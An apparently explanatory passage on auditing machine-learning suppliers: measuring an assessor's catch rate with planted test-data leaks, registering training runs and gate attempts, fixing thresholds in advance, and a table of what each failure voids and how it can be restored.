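An assessor can estimate a gate's error rates by testing it on planted faults. For the pedestrian detector, researchers could train 100 small models, leak test images into the training data of 50, and have assessors examine the records without knowing which is which. If the assessors catch 45 of the 50, the true catch rate is probably between 79% and 96%. The researchers should publish that range and the number of sound models the assessors wrongly rejected. The result covers only the kinds of leak they planted, and a supplier trying to hide a leak may be harder to catch.

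The supplier should register every training run and every attempt at the gate, including abandoned ones. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the successful attempt was the first or the twentieth. The catch rate should determine the limit on attempts, as in the example where two attempts were acceptable and three were not.

The assessor should also set the thresholds before seeing any results. Some thresholds will turn out to be wrong, as MLPerf's reference for Llama apparently was, so the rule needs a procedure for correcting them. Whoever makes the correction shouldn't know which suppliers it would help, and should apply it to every supplier.

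Finally, the rule should state what each failure voids and how the supplier can restore the score:

| Failure | What becomes void | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The test images may have leaked | A pass on those images | A pass on images taken after training ended |
| The tested and delivered versions differ | The score as evidence about the delivered version | A test of the delivered version |
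| The training curve is missing | The claim that training converged, but not an independent test score | Saved checkpoints that show the model had settled |
| The supplier exceeded the limit on attempts | The latest pass at the gate | A different check with a known catch rate |

The supplier needs to know these conditions before training begins, because it can't save checkpoints or register runs afterwards.
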